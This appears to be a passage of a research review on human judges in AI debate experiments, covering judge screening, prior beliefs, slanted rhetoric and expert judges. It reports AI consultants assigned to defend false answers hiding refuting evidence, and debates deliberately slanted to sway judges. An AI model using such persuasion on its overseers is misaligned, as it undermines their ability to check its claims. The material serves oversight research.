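Some debate studies have recruited judges through freelance marketplaces or managed annotation companies. Parrish and colleagues recruited judges for their first study on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. For their second, they switched to freelancers on Upwork so that judges would be more likely to finish a whole batch. Khan and colleagues recruited through Pareto, a company that finds annotators through referrals and vets them. These workers stayed for a week of training, a week of testing, five weeks of trial experiments and four weeks of the main experiment.

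Pareto's workers earned $35 an hour, about twice the $18 that Liu and colleagues paid on Prolific, but the cost per verdict was much closer. Khan and colleagues used over a thousand hours of their work to collect 6,476 verdicts, or at least $5.40 each. Liu and colleagues paid $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, plus $0.50 for a correct verdict, or about $5 in all. A newcomer spends much of the session on instructions, practice and questionnaires, while someone who judges 300 transcripts learns the task only once. These figures exclude platform fees.

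Five teams removed some of the people they had recruited:

| Study | Recruited from | Grounds for removal | People before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Upwork | Weaker application; lower accuracy in a pilot | 144 → 16 |
| Khan and colleagues | Pareto | Low agreement with other judges; poor explanations | 30 → 21 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Prolific | Beliefs that did not fit the design; low-quality work | 650 → 68 |
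| Carro and colleagues | Prolific | Failed attention check; very fast completion; random removal to balance beliefs | about 690 → 507 |
| Liu and colleagues | Prolific | Failed story check; reading too fast | 400 → 369 |

### How Khan and colleagues chose 21 judges

Khan and colleagues started with 30 fluent English speakers whom Pareto had vetted for general reasoning skill. In the first week, each worker judged 24 questions, six each in static debate, interactive debate, static consultancy and interactive consultancy. These were easy QuALITY questions about articles from the magazine *Slate*, and the workers saw the correct answer after each verdict. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions about science fiction stories, again six in each format, and never learned the answers.

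The researchers then scored each worker's second week on two measures. The first was inter-annotator agreement, here meaning how closely a worker's answers matched the group consensus. The second was the quality of the written explanations that workers gave with every verdict. The team rated each worker's whole set of explanations as high, medium or low, based on the quality of the writing. They removed everyone in the bottom quarter on agreement and everyone with a low rating for explanations, which left 21 judges. A quarter of 30 is seven or eight people, so only one or two workers can have been removed for poor explanations alone. The two measures ranked the workers similarly.

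The main experiment began in December 2023. Each judge received 47 new questions across the four formats. The debaters were two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. For each argument, the model wrote 16 versions, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. After three rounds, the human judge gave a credence between 5% and 95%, in steps of five points. The interface did not accept 50%, so judges had to choose a side. They got no feedback on their verdicts.

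The team collected 953 verdicts. Judges were right 88% of the time in debate and 78% of the time in consultancy, and the difference was statistically significant in both the static version (p = 0.001) and the interactive one (p = 0.048). As a baseline, the researchers also collected 480 verdicts from judges who saw only the question and the two answers. These judges were right 60% of the time. They answered a different batch of 24 questions, so the 28-point gap between them and the debate judges may partly reflect the choice of questions. But accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% across all the batches with GPT-4 debaters, which suggests that differences between batches explain little of the gap.

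These results are for debaters from 2023. In 67% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen quotations poorly, often missing one that would have settled the question. Later models argue much better and can probably also lie better, so the 88% figure may be higher or lower for them.

The same people judged both formats, so screening cannot explain why debate beat consultancy, though it may have raised both figures. The comparison in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* is less secure. All 68 judges took part in consultancies, but only 51 went on to judge debates, and the researchers chose those 51 for their engagement and well-argued reasoning. Part of debate's ten-point lead there may therefore come from better judges. Before hearing any arguments, judges were right about 63.2% of the claims in the debates and 61.4% of those in the consultancies, so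 the selected group knew little more about the subject. They may still have been better at weighing arguments.

### Screening with and without the correct answers

Khan and colleagues had the correct answer to every question, but they chose not to simply keep the most accurate workers, because the filter should also work where nobody knows the answers. They trained workers on easy questions and tested them on hard ones because, in practice, supervisors will have answers only for easy questions.

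After choosing the judges, the team checked the workers' accuracy and found that ranking them by accuracy or by agreement gave very similar results. This is encouraging, but both rankings came from the same 24 verdicts. A worker who gets three questions wrong, through poor judgment or bad luck, usually scores lower on both measures. To show that agreement predicts accuracy, the team would have needed to compare each worker's agreement on one set of questions with their accuracy on another.

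The transcripts also introduced luck, because the software generated a new one for each worker, even when two workers had the same question in the same format. A worker could also end up outside the consensus by chance if they were assigned more dishonest consultants than most.

Parrish and colleagues screened on correct answers. They asked applicants to write two short pieces, one on whether logic or evidence helps more in assessing an argument and one telling a persuasive story about their favorite fruit. Of the 144 applicants, 56 earned the top rating. The researchers hired the 32 with the most relevant work experience, favoring teachers, writers and lawyers over programmers and doctors. After a pilot, they kept the 16 who had done best.

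The pilot score was based on answers judges gave after up to five minutes with the story itself, so it measured reading skill as well as skill at judging arguments. In the main experiment, where judges could also look at the story, they answered 75% of questions correctly without the written arguments and 72% with them. People who are good at finding answers in a text may have little use for someone else's arguments about it, so the choice of test may have contributed to the study's finding that debate did not help.

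### When agreement tracks the truth

Suppose two judges answer the same questions, each with two possible answers. One judge is right with probability p and the other with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, meaning that one judge's mistake on a question makes the other's no more likely. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance that they agree is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

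A judge who is right 90% of the time will agree with one who is right 80% of the time on 74% of questions, because both are right on 72% and both are wrong on 2%. A perfect judge would agree with that same colleague on 80% of questions, and a judge who is right 60% of the time on 56%. In this case, the judges who agree with the colleague more often are also more accurate.

How much more often a better judge agrees with a colleague depends on the colleague's accuracy. The agreement rate equals (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p, where p is the judge's accuracy and q is the colleague's, so each additional point of judge accuracy adds 2q − 1 points of agreement. If colleagues are right 88% of the time, as in Khan et al.'s debates, that is 0.76 points. If they are right 57.6% of the time, like Carro et al.'s judges after a debate, it is only 0.15 points, and detecting the difference would take a very large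 number of verdicts. If colleagues are guessing, everyone agrees with them half the time. If they are usually wrong, better judges agree with them less. Carro et al.'s judges were right only 41.3% of the time before the debate, so a filter based on agreement would have favored the people who were most often wrong.

Comparing each judge with a large group measures accuracy better than comparing them with one colleague, as long as the judges' mistakes are independent. If 29 colleagues are each right 80% of the time, their majority will be right more than 99.9% of the time, so how often a judge agrees with the majority is almost equal to how often the judge is right.

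But mistakes are often shared. People who have the same misconception, or who read the same misleading argument, tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose that most judges are misled on 20 out of 100 questions and right on the other 80:

| Judge | Agrees with the majority | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the majority | 100 | 80 |
| Follows the majority on a random 85% of questions | 85 | 71 |
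| Is always right | 80 | 100 |

Screening judges by agreement would put the judge who answers every question correctly in last place, below one who gets 29 questions wrong. This does the most harm on questions where the obvious answer is false, which is where a supervisor most needs a judge who will dissent.

Khan and colleagues' data offer some evidence on how often judges made the same mistakes. When the researchers pooled six judges' verdicts on each question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If mistakes were fully independent, even a simple majority vote among six judges who were each 88% accurate, with a coin toss for ties, would be right 98.6% of the time. The pooled result is close to this, so most mistakes in that experiment seem to have been individual, and agreement was probably a reasonable filter. But each judge read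 a different transcript, so a blunder by one honest debater misled only one judge. Judges who all read the same transcript would share more of their mistakes.

### The differences that remained

The 21 selected judges still varied in accuracy and calibration, but less in debate than in consultancy. Almost all of the extra variation in consultancy came from sessions in which the adviser defended the wrong answer.

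Khan and colleagues' analysis of the mistakes suggests why. Dishonest consultants would quote passages that seemed to support their answer and avoid those that refuted it. In 74% of wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to obtain the refuting evidence. When no contrary evidence appears, a judge cannot easily tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage.

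Some of the differences in judges' accuracy are also due to chance. Each judge gave about 23 verdicts in debate and 23 in consultancy. If all 21 judges were equally skilled, luck alone would spread their accuracies with a standard deviation of about seven percentage points in debate and nine in consultancy, because results vary more when accuracy is closer to 50%. Still, in Michael and colleagues' model, judges also differed most in consultancies with an AI adviser. Careful selection may therefore matter more when judges rely on a single AI adviser than when they judge debates.

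### Attention checks

Experimenters on open platforms mostly screen for attention. Liu and colleagues made participants wait a minimum time on each turn of the debate and mark it as read before continuing. After the verdict, participants answered a question about the story. They excluded 31 of the 400 participants for failing this question or reading faster than 400 words per minute.

For their attention check, Carro and colleagues asked about an uncontroversial aspect of the topic so that the question would not hint at either side. They removed people who failed the check or finished very quickly, and removed others at random to balance participants' prior beliefs. The loss of about 27% of their recruits includes these random removals, so it overstates the failure rate. They also told participants not to consult the internet or chatbots, but this rule is hard to enforce in an online survey,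 and an attention check does not test whether people followed it.

Both teams ran their checks after participants had read the transcript, which can bias comparisons between kinds of transcript. If one kind is harder to get through, more of its readers will fail, and those who remain will be unusually patient. In some of Liu and colleagues' debates, one side was deliberately long-winded. People who skim such a debate may be the ones most impressed by its length, so excluding them could make long-windedness look less persuasive than it is. A check before the debate avoids this problem but misses people who lose interest halfway through.

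Judges who pass screening can still be inattentive. Khan and colleagues' judges were well paid and had passed two rounds of vetting, yet inattention contributed to 25% of their wrong verdicts in debate, or about 3% of all the debates they judged. In another 4% of the wrong verdicts, the judge's explanation showed that they had meant to choose the other answer.

### Discarding verdicts instead of judges

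Experimenters can also keep every judge and discard the verdicts that judges are unsure about. When Khan and colleagues dropped all static debate verdicts with a credence below 75%, they kept 65% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 94%. Out of every 100 verdicts, the filter keeps 61 right and four wrong, and discards 27 right and eight wrong. It removes two-thirds of the mistakes, but more than a third of the questions then need another judge or another method.

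Filtering verdicts by confidence worked less well for Carro and colleagues, whose judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Across single-judge debates and group deliberations, accuracy after the debate was 61.3%. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of 75 or more raised it to 74%. A cutoff of 85 raised it to just 75% and kept 27.6% of the verdicts. Verdicts below 85 were right about 56% of the time, not much better than guessing.

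Filtering by confidence works only if judges are less sure when they are wrong, and a persuasive adviser can undermine this. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while their accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. Khan and colleagues' judges were, if anything, underconfident in debate, but they had spent an hour or two on a calibration game beforehand. Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident when they were most sure. A confidence cutoff that works for one group of judges may therefore let through too many mistakes from another.

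Parrish and colleagues let judges discard their own uncertain answers by paying a small bonus for abstaining. At first, abstaining paid best for judges who were less than 60% sure. Few judges abstained, and several explained that they disliked appearing indecisive or thought the task was to pick an answer. The researchers then changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid best below 75%, and told judges that knowing when to abstain was a key part of the task. Among judges who had read both rounds of arguments, abstentions rose from 7% to 22%. Accuracy on the remaining questions went from 78% to 83%, but the new bonuses had no statistically significant effect on accuracy.

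### The rejected judges

Khan and colleagues report no verdicts in the main experiment from the nine people they removed, and Parrish and colleagues report none from the lower half of their pilot. Without those results, nobody can say whether the screening improved accuracy, or by how much. High accuracy among the selected judges doesn't show that screening helped, because the rejected judges might have been just as accurate.

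A rough calculation suggests that screening judges raised accuracy in debate only slightly. In Michael and colleagues' model, judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about five points. On a test of 24 questions, luck adds a spread of about seven points. Removing the bottom 30% would raise average accuracy by only about 1.4 points, even if the researchers ranked people by correct answers. The gain would be larger if a few of the recruits were hardly trying. It could be zero or negative if the filter removed people who were right when the majority was wrong.

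Testing all nine rejected judges on the same 47 questions would have cost only about $2,300, at $5.40 per verdict, and would have measured the difference between rejected and selected judges to within roughly four percentage points.

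## Judges' prior beliefs and their response to rhetoric

Two judges can weigh the arguments in a debate equally well and still reach opposite verdicts because they started with different opinions. Suppose the arguments favor the correct answer by three to one. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, each judge multiplies their starting odds by three. A judge who starts out 80% confident in the correct answer (odds of 4 to 1) ends at 92% (12 to 1). A judge who starts at 20% (1 to 4) ends at 43% (3 to 4) and picks the wrong answer. An employer who looked only at the verdicts would keep the first judge and reject the second, although both updated correctly on the arguments.

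Anyone choosing judges therefore has to decide how to handle the judges' opinions as well as their skill. An opinion can also distort how a judge weighs arguments, the belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues in 2018. Experiments with QuALITY mostly avoid both problems, but people who supervise AI systems on medicine or politics will often have opinions about the subject.

Judges may also have an opinion about the AI system. According to *Confirmation bias*, the ideal judge would start out neutral and not know which answer the system favors. In its main experiment, 106 freelancers answered questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban after seeing an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They then did research online, and became more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. The experiment had no opposing debater,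 whereas in a debate between two copies of one model, the judge can't choose an answer simply by siding with the model.

Experimenters can measure judges' starting opinions in two ways. Khan and colleagues had judges answer some questions without a debate, which gives an average starting opinion but doesn't show which judges changed their minds. Experimenters can also ask each judge for a verdict before and after the debate. This takes only a minute, but judges who have just committed to an answer may be more reluctant to abandon it. Two studies of prior beliefs used this method, and neither had a comparison group that skipped the first verdict.

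### Mainstream and skeptical judges on COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, researchers recruited 34 judges with mainstream scientific views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One true claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks, which someone who strongly believes in masks might reject.

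Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debated whether a claim was true, or a single copy argued for one side in a consultancy. The models could cite reference sources, and judges could question them over three rounds. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after each session. The researchers kept 448 sessions of each format.

| Judges | Format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
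| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Skeptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and skeptics. Its lead over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for skeptics (4.7 points) because consultancy, which uses a single adviser, made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate.

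Mainstream judges seem to have trusted the consultant more. The study's breakdown of verdicts implies that they sided with the consultant in 78% of sessions, compared with 67% for skeptics. The two groups did about equally well when the consultant was right (86% and 82% correct), but when it was wrong, mainstream judges reached the correct verdict only 29% of the time, compared with 47% for skeptics. People who doubt official advice about a pandemic may also be slower to believe a confident chatbot, which would help them when the chatbot is wrong. The study did not measure trust in AI, so this explanation is a guess.

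The difference between the groups could also be due to chance. The effect of belief on debate's advantage over consultancy was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and neither was the skeptics' 4.7-point difference by itself (p = 0.2). The overall ten-point lead has stronger statistical support, though the extra screening of the debate judges may account for part of it.

Like their accuracy, judges' Brier scores improved after a debate and worsened after a consultancy. Part of this worsening came from judges who began and ended with the wrong answer. Among mainstream judges in this group, confidence rose by 20 points after a consultancy and by ten after a debate. Judges remained overconfident in both formats, especially when they were more than 80% sure.

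Judges' confidence in their first answer seems to have mattered more than which camp they belonged to. When judges were initially less than 40% sure, debate corrected 62% of their wrong answers and overturned 12% of their right ones. When they were at least 70% sure, it corrected only 33% and overturned 13%. These rates imply that debate raised accuracy from about 57% to 77% when judges began unsure, and from about 70% to 71% when they began sure.

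The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* added human judges for claims about climate change. It reports that debate led consultancy by 4 to 10 points across COVID-19 and climate change. The lead on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lead on climate change was probably about 4.

### Judges who start out wrong

COVID-19 was a poor subject for finding judges with false beliefs, because skeptics were nearly as accurate as everyone else on the specific claims. Carro and colleagues chose ten less familiar scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, exascale computers and mirror-image molecules. For each topic, they wrote one true and one false general statement, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They also wrote ten pairs of specific statements per topic. In one pair, the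 true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the government only paid for research and then lost interest.

Each participant first chose a general statement, which showed whether they had the right idea about the topic. They then chose a specific statement, rated their confidence, read a debate about the two specific statements, and chose again. The debaters were two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Every debate existed in two versions with the order of the speakers swapped. In consultancies, participants could question a single copy of the same model. The numbers of judges are small enough to count individually:

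| Format | General belief | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Correct | 47 | 29 | 33 | 6 | 2 |
| Debate | Incorrect | 45 | 9 | 20 | 13 | 2 |
| Consultancy | Correct | 48 | 29 | 28 | 10 | 11 |
| Consultancy | Incorrect | 32 | 12 | 11 | 6 | 7 |

After a debate, 19 people had moved to the correct answer and 4 away from it. This raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). After a consultancy, 16 had moved to the correct answer and 18 away from it, so the consultants persuaded people of false statements as readily as true ones.

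Judges with an incorrect general belief gained 24 points from debate, and those with a correct one gained nine. However, debate corrected similar shares of the wrong answers in both groups, 13 out of 36 and six out of 18. Judges with an incorrect belief gained more because they started with more wrong answers. Even after the debate, only 44% of them were right. There was no sign in these small groups that a false belief made judges less responsive to argument.

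The 16-point gain probably overstates debate's effect on such judges. Carro and colleagues ran two further experiments in which people read the same kind of debate alone before discussing it with others. Before the discussion, accuracy rose by 11 points among 127 people in one experiment and by only four points among 105 in the other. Across all three experiments, debate corrected 58 of 324 people and misled 25, raising accuracy from 48% to 59%. This is a clear benefit, although about four in ten judges still had the wrong answer.

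The comparison with consultancy is also weaker than the separate results suggest. The debate judges happened to start with accuracy ten points lower than the consultancy judges, so they had more room to improve. They finished nine points ahead, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of 92 and 80. Consultancy judges could ask questions while debate judges could only read, so the presence of an opponent was not the only difference between the formats. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from sources such as NASA, and no subject experts checked them.

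### Slanted arguments about detective stories

Judges with no opinion about a question can still be swayed by how a debater presents an argument. Liu and colleagues tested this with four short detective stories in which the culprit was known. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had most often blamed. Both debaters had read the story, but the judge had not. Each debater described the scene, made a case and replied to the other.

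The researchers produced one plain debate per story and 64 slanted versions. In a slanted version, one side argued in a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, while the other side's text stayed the same. The four styles relied on first impressions, faulty reasoning, technical-sounding language and length. Half of the slanted versions favored the side accusing the culprit and half favored the side accusing the innocent suspect, so the researchers could separate the effect of style from the effect of being right. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate.

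In the slanted debates, 58.6% of verdicts went to the slanted side. If the slant had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%, because each side had the slant equally often. Liu and colleagues estimated the effect with a logistic model:

log-odds of choosing the first speaker = α + βX

Here X is 1 if the first speaker's arguments were slanted, −1 if the second speaker's were, and 0 if neither side's were. With the fitted values, α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, the predicted share of judges choosing the first speaker is 69.3% when the first speaker's arguments are slanted and 52.0% when the second speaker's are. The effect of the slant is half the difference between these shares, 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002).

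The effect may be less uniform than this model assumes. In the plain debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker. That share was 66.9% when the first speaker's arguments were slanted and 49.7% when the second speaker's were, so in the raw data slant helped only the second speaker. This difference between the sides may be due to chance, because only 72 people judged plain debates. The experiment provides good evidence that moving the slant from one side to the other changes verdicts, but weaker evidence that adding slant helps the debater who uses it.

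It also can't show which kinds of slant work. The estimates for the four kinds ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, each based on only about 75 judges, and none was statistically significant on its own.

The researchers had selected the slanted debates for their effect on AI judges. Six language models judged each debate, and it went into the study only if at least one model moved toward the slanted side and none moved away. The researchers rewrote the debates that failed this test. A typical attempt at slanting an argument might therefore move people by less than 8.6 points. But a debater trained on human verdicts would also drop tactics that didn't work.

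Liu and colleagues' judges were right only 52% of the time overall, and 51% of the time in the plain debates. Slant did not lower their average accuracy, because it favored the right answer as often as the wrong one. The results imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the culprit's accuser used slant and 43% when the innocent suspect's accuser did. If only dishonest debaters used slant, the 43% figure would be the relevant one.

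#### Speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when that side spoke second (p < 0.001). The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% versus 32%. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, which they had balanced across the stories.

However, the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two stories and always second in the other two, so comparing the orders also means comparing different stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, 72% and 66% were right about the two stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first, which concerned a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, compared with 51% and 29% for the other two. Speaking first may have made the culprit's accuser more convincing, or those stories may have had clearer evidence.

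The p-value treats the judges as hundreds of independent tests of speaking order, but there were only four stories. If the researchers had assigned the order at random and it had no effect, there would still be a one-in-six chance that the culprit's accuser spoke first in both of the easiest stories. Showing half of each story's judges the speakers in reverse order would have separated the effect of order from differences between the stories, without requiring more judges. Carro and colleagues provide this control with swapped versions of each debate.

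#### Noticing the slant

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether either side had seemed biased. Among those who had read a slanted debate, 55% said they noticed bias, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the slanted side, and 11% also named the kind of slant.

Judges who correctly identified the slanted side had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for other judges (p = 0.014). Noticing the slant may have made them less likely to be swayed by it. But judges were asked about slant after giving their verdicts, so those who had already rejected a debater may have been more willing to call that debater biased. Judges who identified the slanted side were also no more accurate than the others (52% against 51%), because that side was right half the time and distrusting it meant rejecting some correct answers.

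Nobody knows whether some people are consistently easier to sway than others. With one debate per person, a judge who chose the slanted side may have been swayed by the slant or may have found that side more convincing even without it. To screen judges for resistance to slant, experimenters would have to give each candidate many debates, with the slant sometimes favoring the true side and sometimes the false one. A candidate's score would be the difference between their accuracy in the two cases.

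### Does a confident verdict mean more?

In Carro and colleagues' debates, the most confident 28% of verdicts were right 75% of the time. Liu and colleagues found no such relationship between confidence and accuracy. In the detective debates, 29% of judges gave one of the top two confidence ratings on a seven-point scale, and fewer than half of them were right.

In the slanted debates, each extra point of confidence was associated with 19% higher odds that the judge had chosen the slanted side. If a persuasive style makes judges both more likely to agree and more confident, their confidence will partly measure persuasion. The evidence for this is thin, because the relationship barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048) and Liu and colleagues tested many relationships of this kind.

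The choice of questions may explain more. As Carro and colleagues note, a person's confidence can reflect how popular an opinion is, so confident people will tend to be right when the popular answer is correct and wrong when it is false. Carro and colleagues used 100 pairs of statements, so a few misleading ones could have little effect. Liu and colleagues used four stories, and in one of them 71% of the judges who explained their verdicts picked the innocent suspect. If those judges were also unusually confident, that story alone could erase the relationship between confidence and accuracy.

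Prior knowledge may also have played a part. Some of Carro and colleagues' participants probably knew something about nuclear fusion or black holes before the debate, which would have made them both more confident and more often right. The judges of the detective debates had no such knowledge, so their confidence came almost entirely from debates that had given them little help in finding the culprit.

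Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by adding the slants to debates about Carro and colleagues' 100 pairs of statements. Until then, a supervisor who plans to trust only confident verdicts should first test the confidence cutoff on questions and arguments like those the judges will face.

### Excluding, balancing and matching judges

The most direct way to handle prior beliefs is to exclude judges whose beliefs are false. In Carro and colleagues' debates, this would have raised final accuracy from 58% to 70%. But most of that advantage existed before the debate began, so the filter would mainly select people who already knew something about the topic. The filter also requires someone to know which belief is true. On a disputed question, the organizers would exclude people who disagree with them, and if the organizers were wrong, they would lose the judges most likely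 to say so.

On COVID-19, excluding skeptics would have gained only one point, because mainstream judges finished at 71.1% and the whole group at 70.1%.

Organizers could instead exclude anyone with a strong opinion, whatever it is. They can do this without knowing the truth, and it makes for a cleaner test of the debate because little of the final accuracy can come from judges' prior beliefs. However, it would have lowered the average accuracy of verdicts on COVID-19, because judges who began at least 70% sure finished with an accuracy of 70.7%, slightly above the overall average. These judges changed their minds less, but they also knew more. Carro and colleagues likewise found that less confident judges gained more from debate, by about four percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant.

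Balancing means recruiting equal numbers of judges from each side of a dispute. An experiment needs people on both sides to measure how often debate corrects mistakes and how often it creates them. Balance also matters when judges vote. Carro and colleagues sorted judges who had read the same debate into panels of three and took a majority vote. Where most members had a correct general belief, the panels' accuracy rose from 67% before the debate to 83% after it. Where most had an incorrect one, it rose from 19% to 42%. The members' starting beliefs had a larger effect on accuracy than the debate did.

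Balancing the pool of judges by prior belief keeps one belief from always having the majority, whereas adding more judges from the same community would not. It should also reduce AI debaters' incentive to appeal to a particular belief, although none of these experiments trained debaters on the judges' verdicts. However, on questions where one side is right, a balanced panel will do worse than a panel drawn from that side.

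Experimenters comparing two formats need to match the judges' beliefs across them. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, 60% of the consultancy group had a correct general belief, while the debate group was almost evenly divided. Giving judges with correct and incorrect beliefs equal weight in each format lowers consultancy's final accuracy from 49% to 46% and leaves debate's at 57%. Debate's lead grows from nine points to 11, which could still be due to chance. Randomly assigning people to a format within each belief group would make this adjustment unnecessary.

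All these methods depend on asking about the right belief. Carro and colleagues' participants gave specific answers that fit their general belief only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On COVID-19, the labels "mainstream" and "skeptical" barely predicted who would get a particular claim right. A short question about the exact claim, asked just before the debate, is a better guide to a judge's prior belief than a survey of general outlook. It also lets organizers keep more people, because a judge with a firm opinion about masks may have none about vaccines and can judge a vaccine debate instead.

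## Expert judges compared with non-experts

Debate researchers use the word "expert" in three senses. Subject experts know the field the question comes from, so some of them start a debate with correct beliefs. Other people are called experts because they have read the source text, or because they have experience in debating or judging. Someone can be an expert in one sense but not another. For example, a champion debater may know no chemistry, and a chemist may not have read the short story being debated.

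The human studies combined the three in different ways:

| Study | Knowledge of the subject | Access to the source | Experience of debating or judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Almost none, since the stories were obscure | Short quotations | Mostly college debaters |
| Khan and colleagues | Almost none, for the same reason | Short quotations | Two weeks of judging beforehand |
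| *NYU code debates update postmortem* | No programming | All of the code | Had judged for Khan and colleagues |
| Carro and colleagues | No expertise in the topics | No hidden text | None required |
| Liu and colleagues | Varying familiarity with detective stories | The debate only | Varied |

None of these teams recruited subject experts as judges.

### "Experts" who have read the story

In studies based on QuALITY, expertise usually means access to the text. Mester explains in *Arguing for the Truth?* that Khan and colleagues' debaters count as experts because they are stronger than the judge and have access to the text, which the judge lacks. An "expert judge" in these studies is one who also has the text. Kenton and colleagues compared expert and non-expert AI judges by having them answer questions with and without the text.

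The expert score is a useful ceiling for judging how much debate helps non-experts. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 60% of the time with only the question and 88% of the time after a debate. If people with access to the story would score 92%, that access would add 32 percentage points to the question-only score, and debate adds 28 of them.

An expert judge in these experiments is someone who has read the story being debated, which takes a good reader about half an hour. A literature professor who hasn't read it counts as a non-expert. The gap between expert and non-expert scores therefore doesn't show whether a doctor would judge medical debates better than a layperson, because a doctor's advantage comes from years of training, which no experimenter can provide in a document.

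### Knowing too much or too little

Subject experts who already know the answer can give the right verdict without reading the debate, which makes it harder to measure differences between formats. Suppose judges with no knowledge of the subject would score 84% in debate and 74% in consultancy, as they did with Michael and colleagues' human debaters. Experts who know 60% of the answers, never change their minds about those, and judge the rest like everyone else would score 94% in debate and 90% in consultancy. The difference between the formats shrinks from ten points to four. Detecting it at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 750 verdicts per format instead of 260.

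This kind of knowledge may have inflated the results of an earlier experiment. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question a language model did better on hard questions than either the people or the model alone. *Confirmation bias* reanalyzes their data and finds that, on factual exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. It suggests that some participants answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy does better than either the person or the model alone without anyone evaluating an argument, and it stops working once the model knows everything the person does. Alternatively, people may have talked longer about questions they found harder, which would produce the same pattern.

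A debate can also lead a well-informed judge to abandon a correct answer. Among Carro and colleagues' AI judges, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the true statement 85% of the time before a debate and 79% afterward, while GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant. The human judges started with far lower accuracy, so they had more room to improve and fewer correct answers to abandon.

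Judges who know too little may be unable to check any of the debaters' claims, which leaves them to decide by tone, confidence or consistency, all of which a liar can learn to imitate. The ideal test therefore needs judges who can't answer the question but can verify some of the steps that lead to the answer.

### Non-programmers judging computer code

To find non-expert judges for its code debates, a New York University team hired five people who couldn't program. Each question showed a short Python function, an input, and two possible outputs, and GPT-4 had invented the false one. The judges could see all of the code and could look things up in a search box.

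One function began with the numbers 0, 0 and 1, and each later number was the sum of the previous three. Judges had to decide whether f(8) was 21 or 24. The values from f(0) to f(8) are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13 and 24, so anyone who understood the rule could find the answer by addition.

In each of two pilots, every judge took part in two debates and two consultancies, spread over the same four questions.

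| | Pilot 1 | Pilot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | HumanEval, a set of short programming problems | APPS, at the harder "interview" level |
| Debaters and consultants | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
| Correct verdicts in debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts in consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average credence in the correct answer, debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Average credence in the correct answer, consultancy | 82% | 70% |
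| Average turns, debate and consultancy | 5.5 and 7.4 | 7.6 and 8.1 |
| Average searches, debate and consultancy | 1.6 and 2.3 | 1.9 and 0.8 |

Judges reached the correct verdict 19 times with consultancy and 16 times with debate, but chance would produce a gap that large about a third of the time. The postmortem does not include a score for judges working without any AI, so it is unclear how much either format helped.

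Both wrong debate verdicts in the first pilot were about the same function. It looks like a standard routine for writing a number in another base, but it subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it. For 8 in base 3, it therefore returns 222 instead of 22. A programmer who mistook it for the standard routine and answered from memory would have been wrong too.

#### What went wrong

The team wanted consultancy to be hard for judges, because they assumed that an AI system that understands code can exploit a person who doesn't. Judges who see through nearly every dishonest consultant contradict that assumption. In the first pilot, judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 80% when the consultant argued against it, almost as high as when the consultant argued for it (84%). In the second, the average credences imply that only two of the ten consultants argued for the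 wrong answer, so the 90% accuracy mostly reflects judges believing honest advice.

According to the postmortem, the main problem was that the models were bad at defending false answers. GPT-4 Turbo argued in vague generalities and ignored instructions to discuss the actual values in the code. The judge noticed when one of its consultants, which had to claim that "Hello world" contained a sentence beginning with "I", appealed to the function's "abstract" and "metaphorical" meaning.

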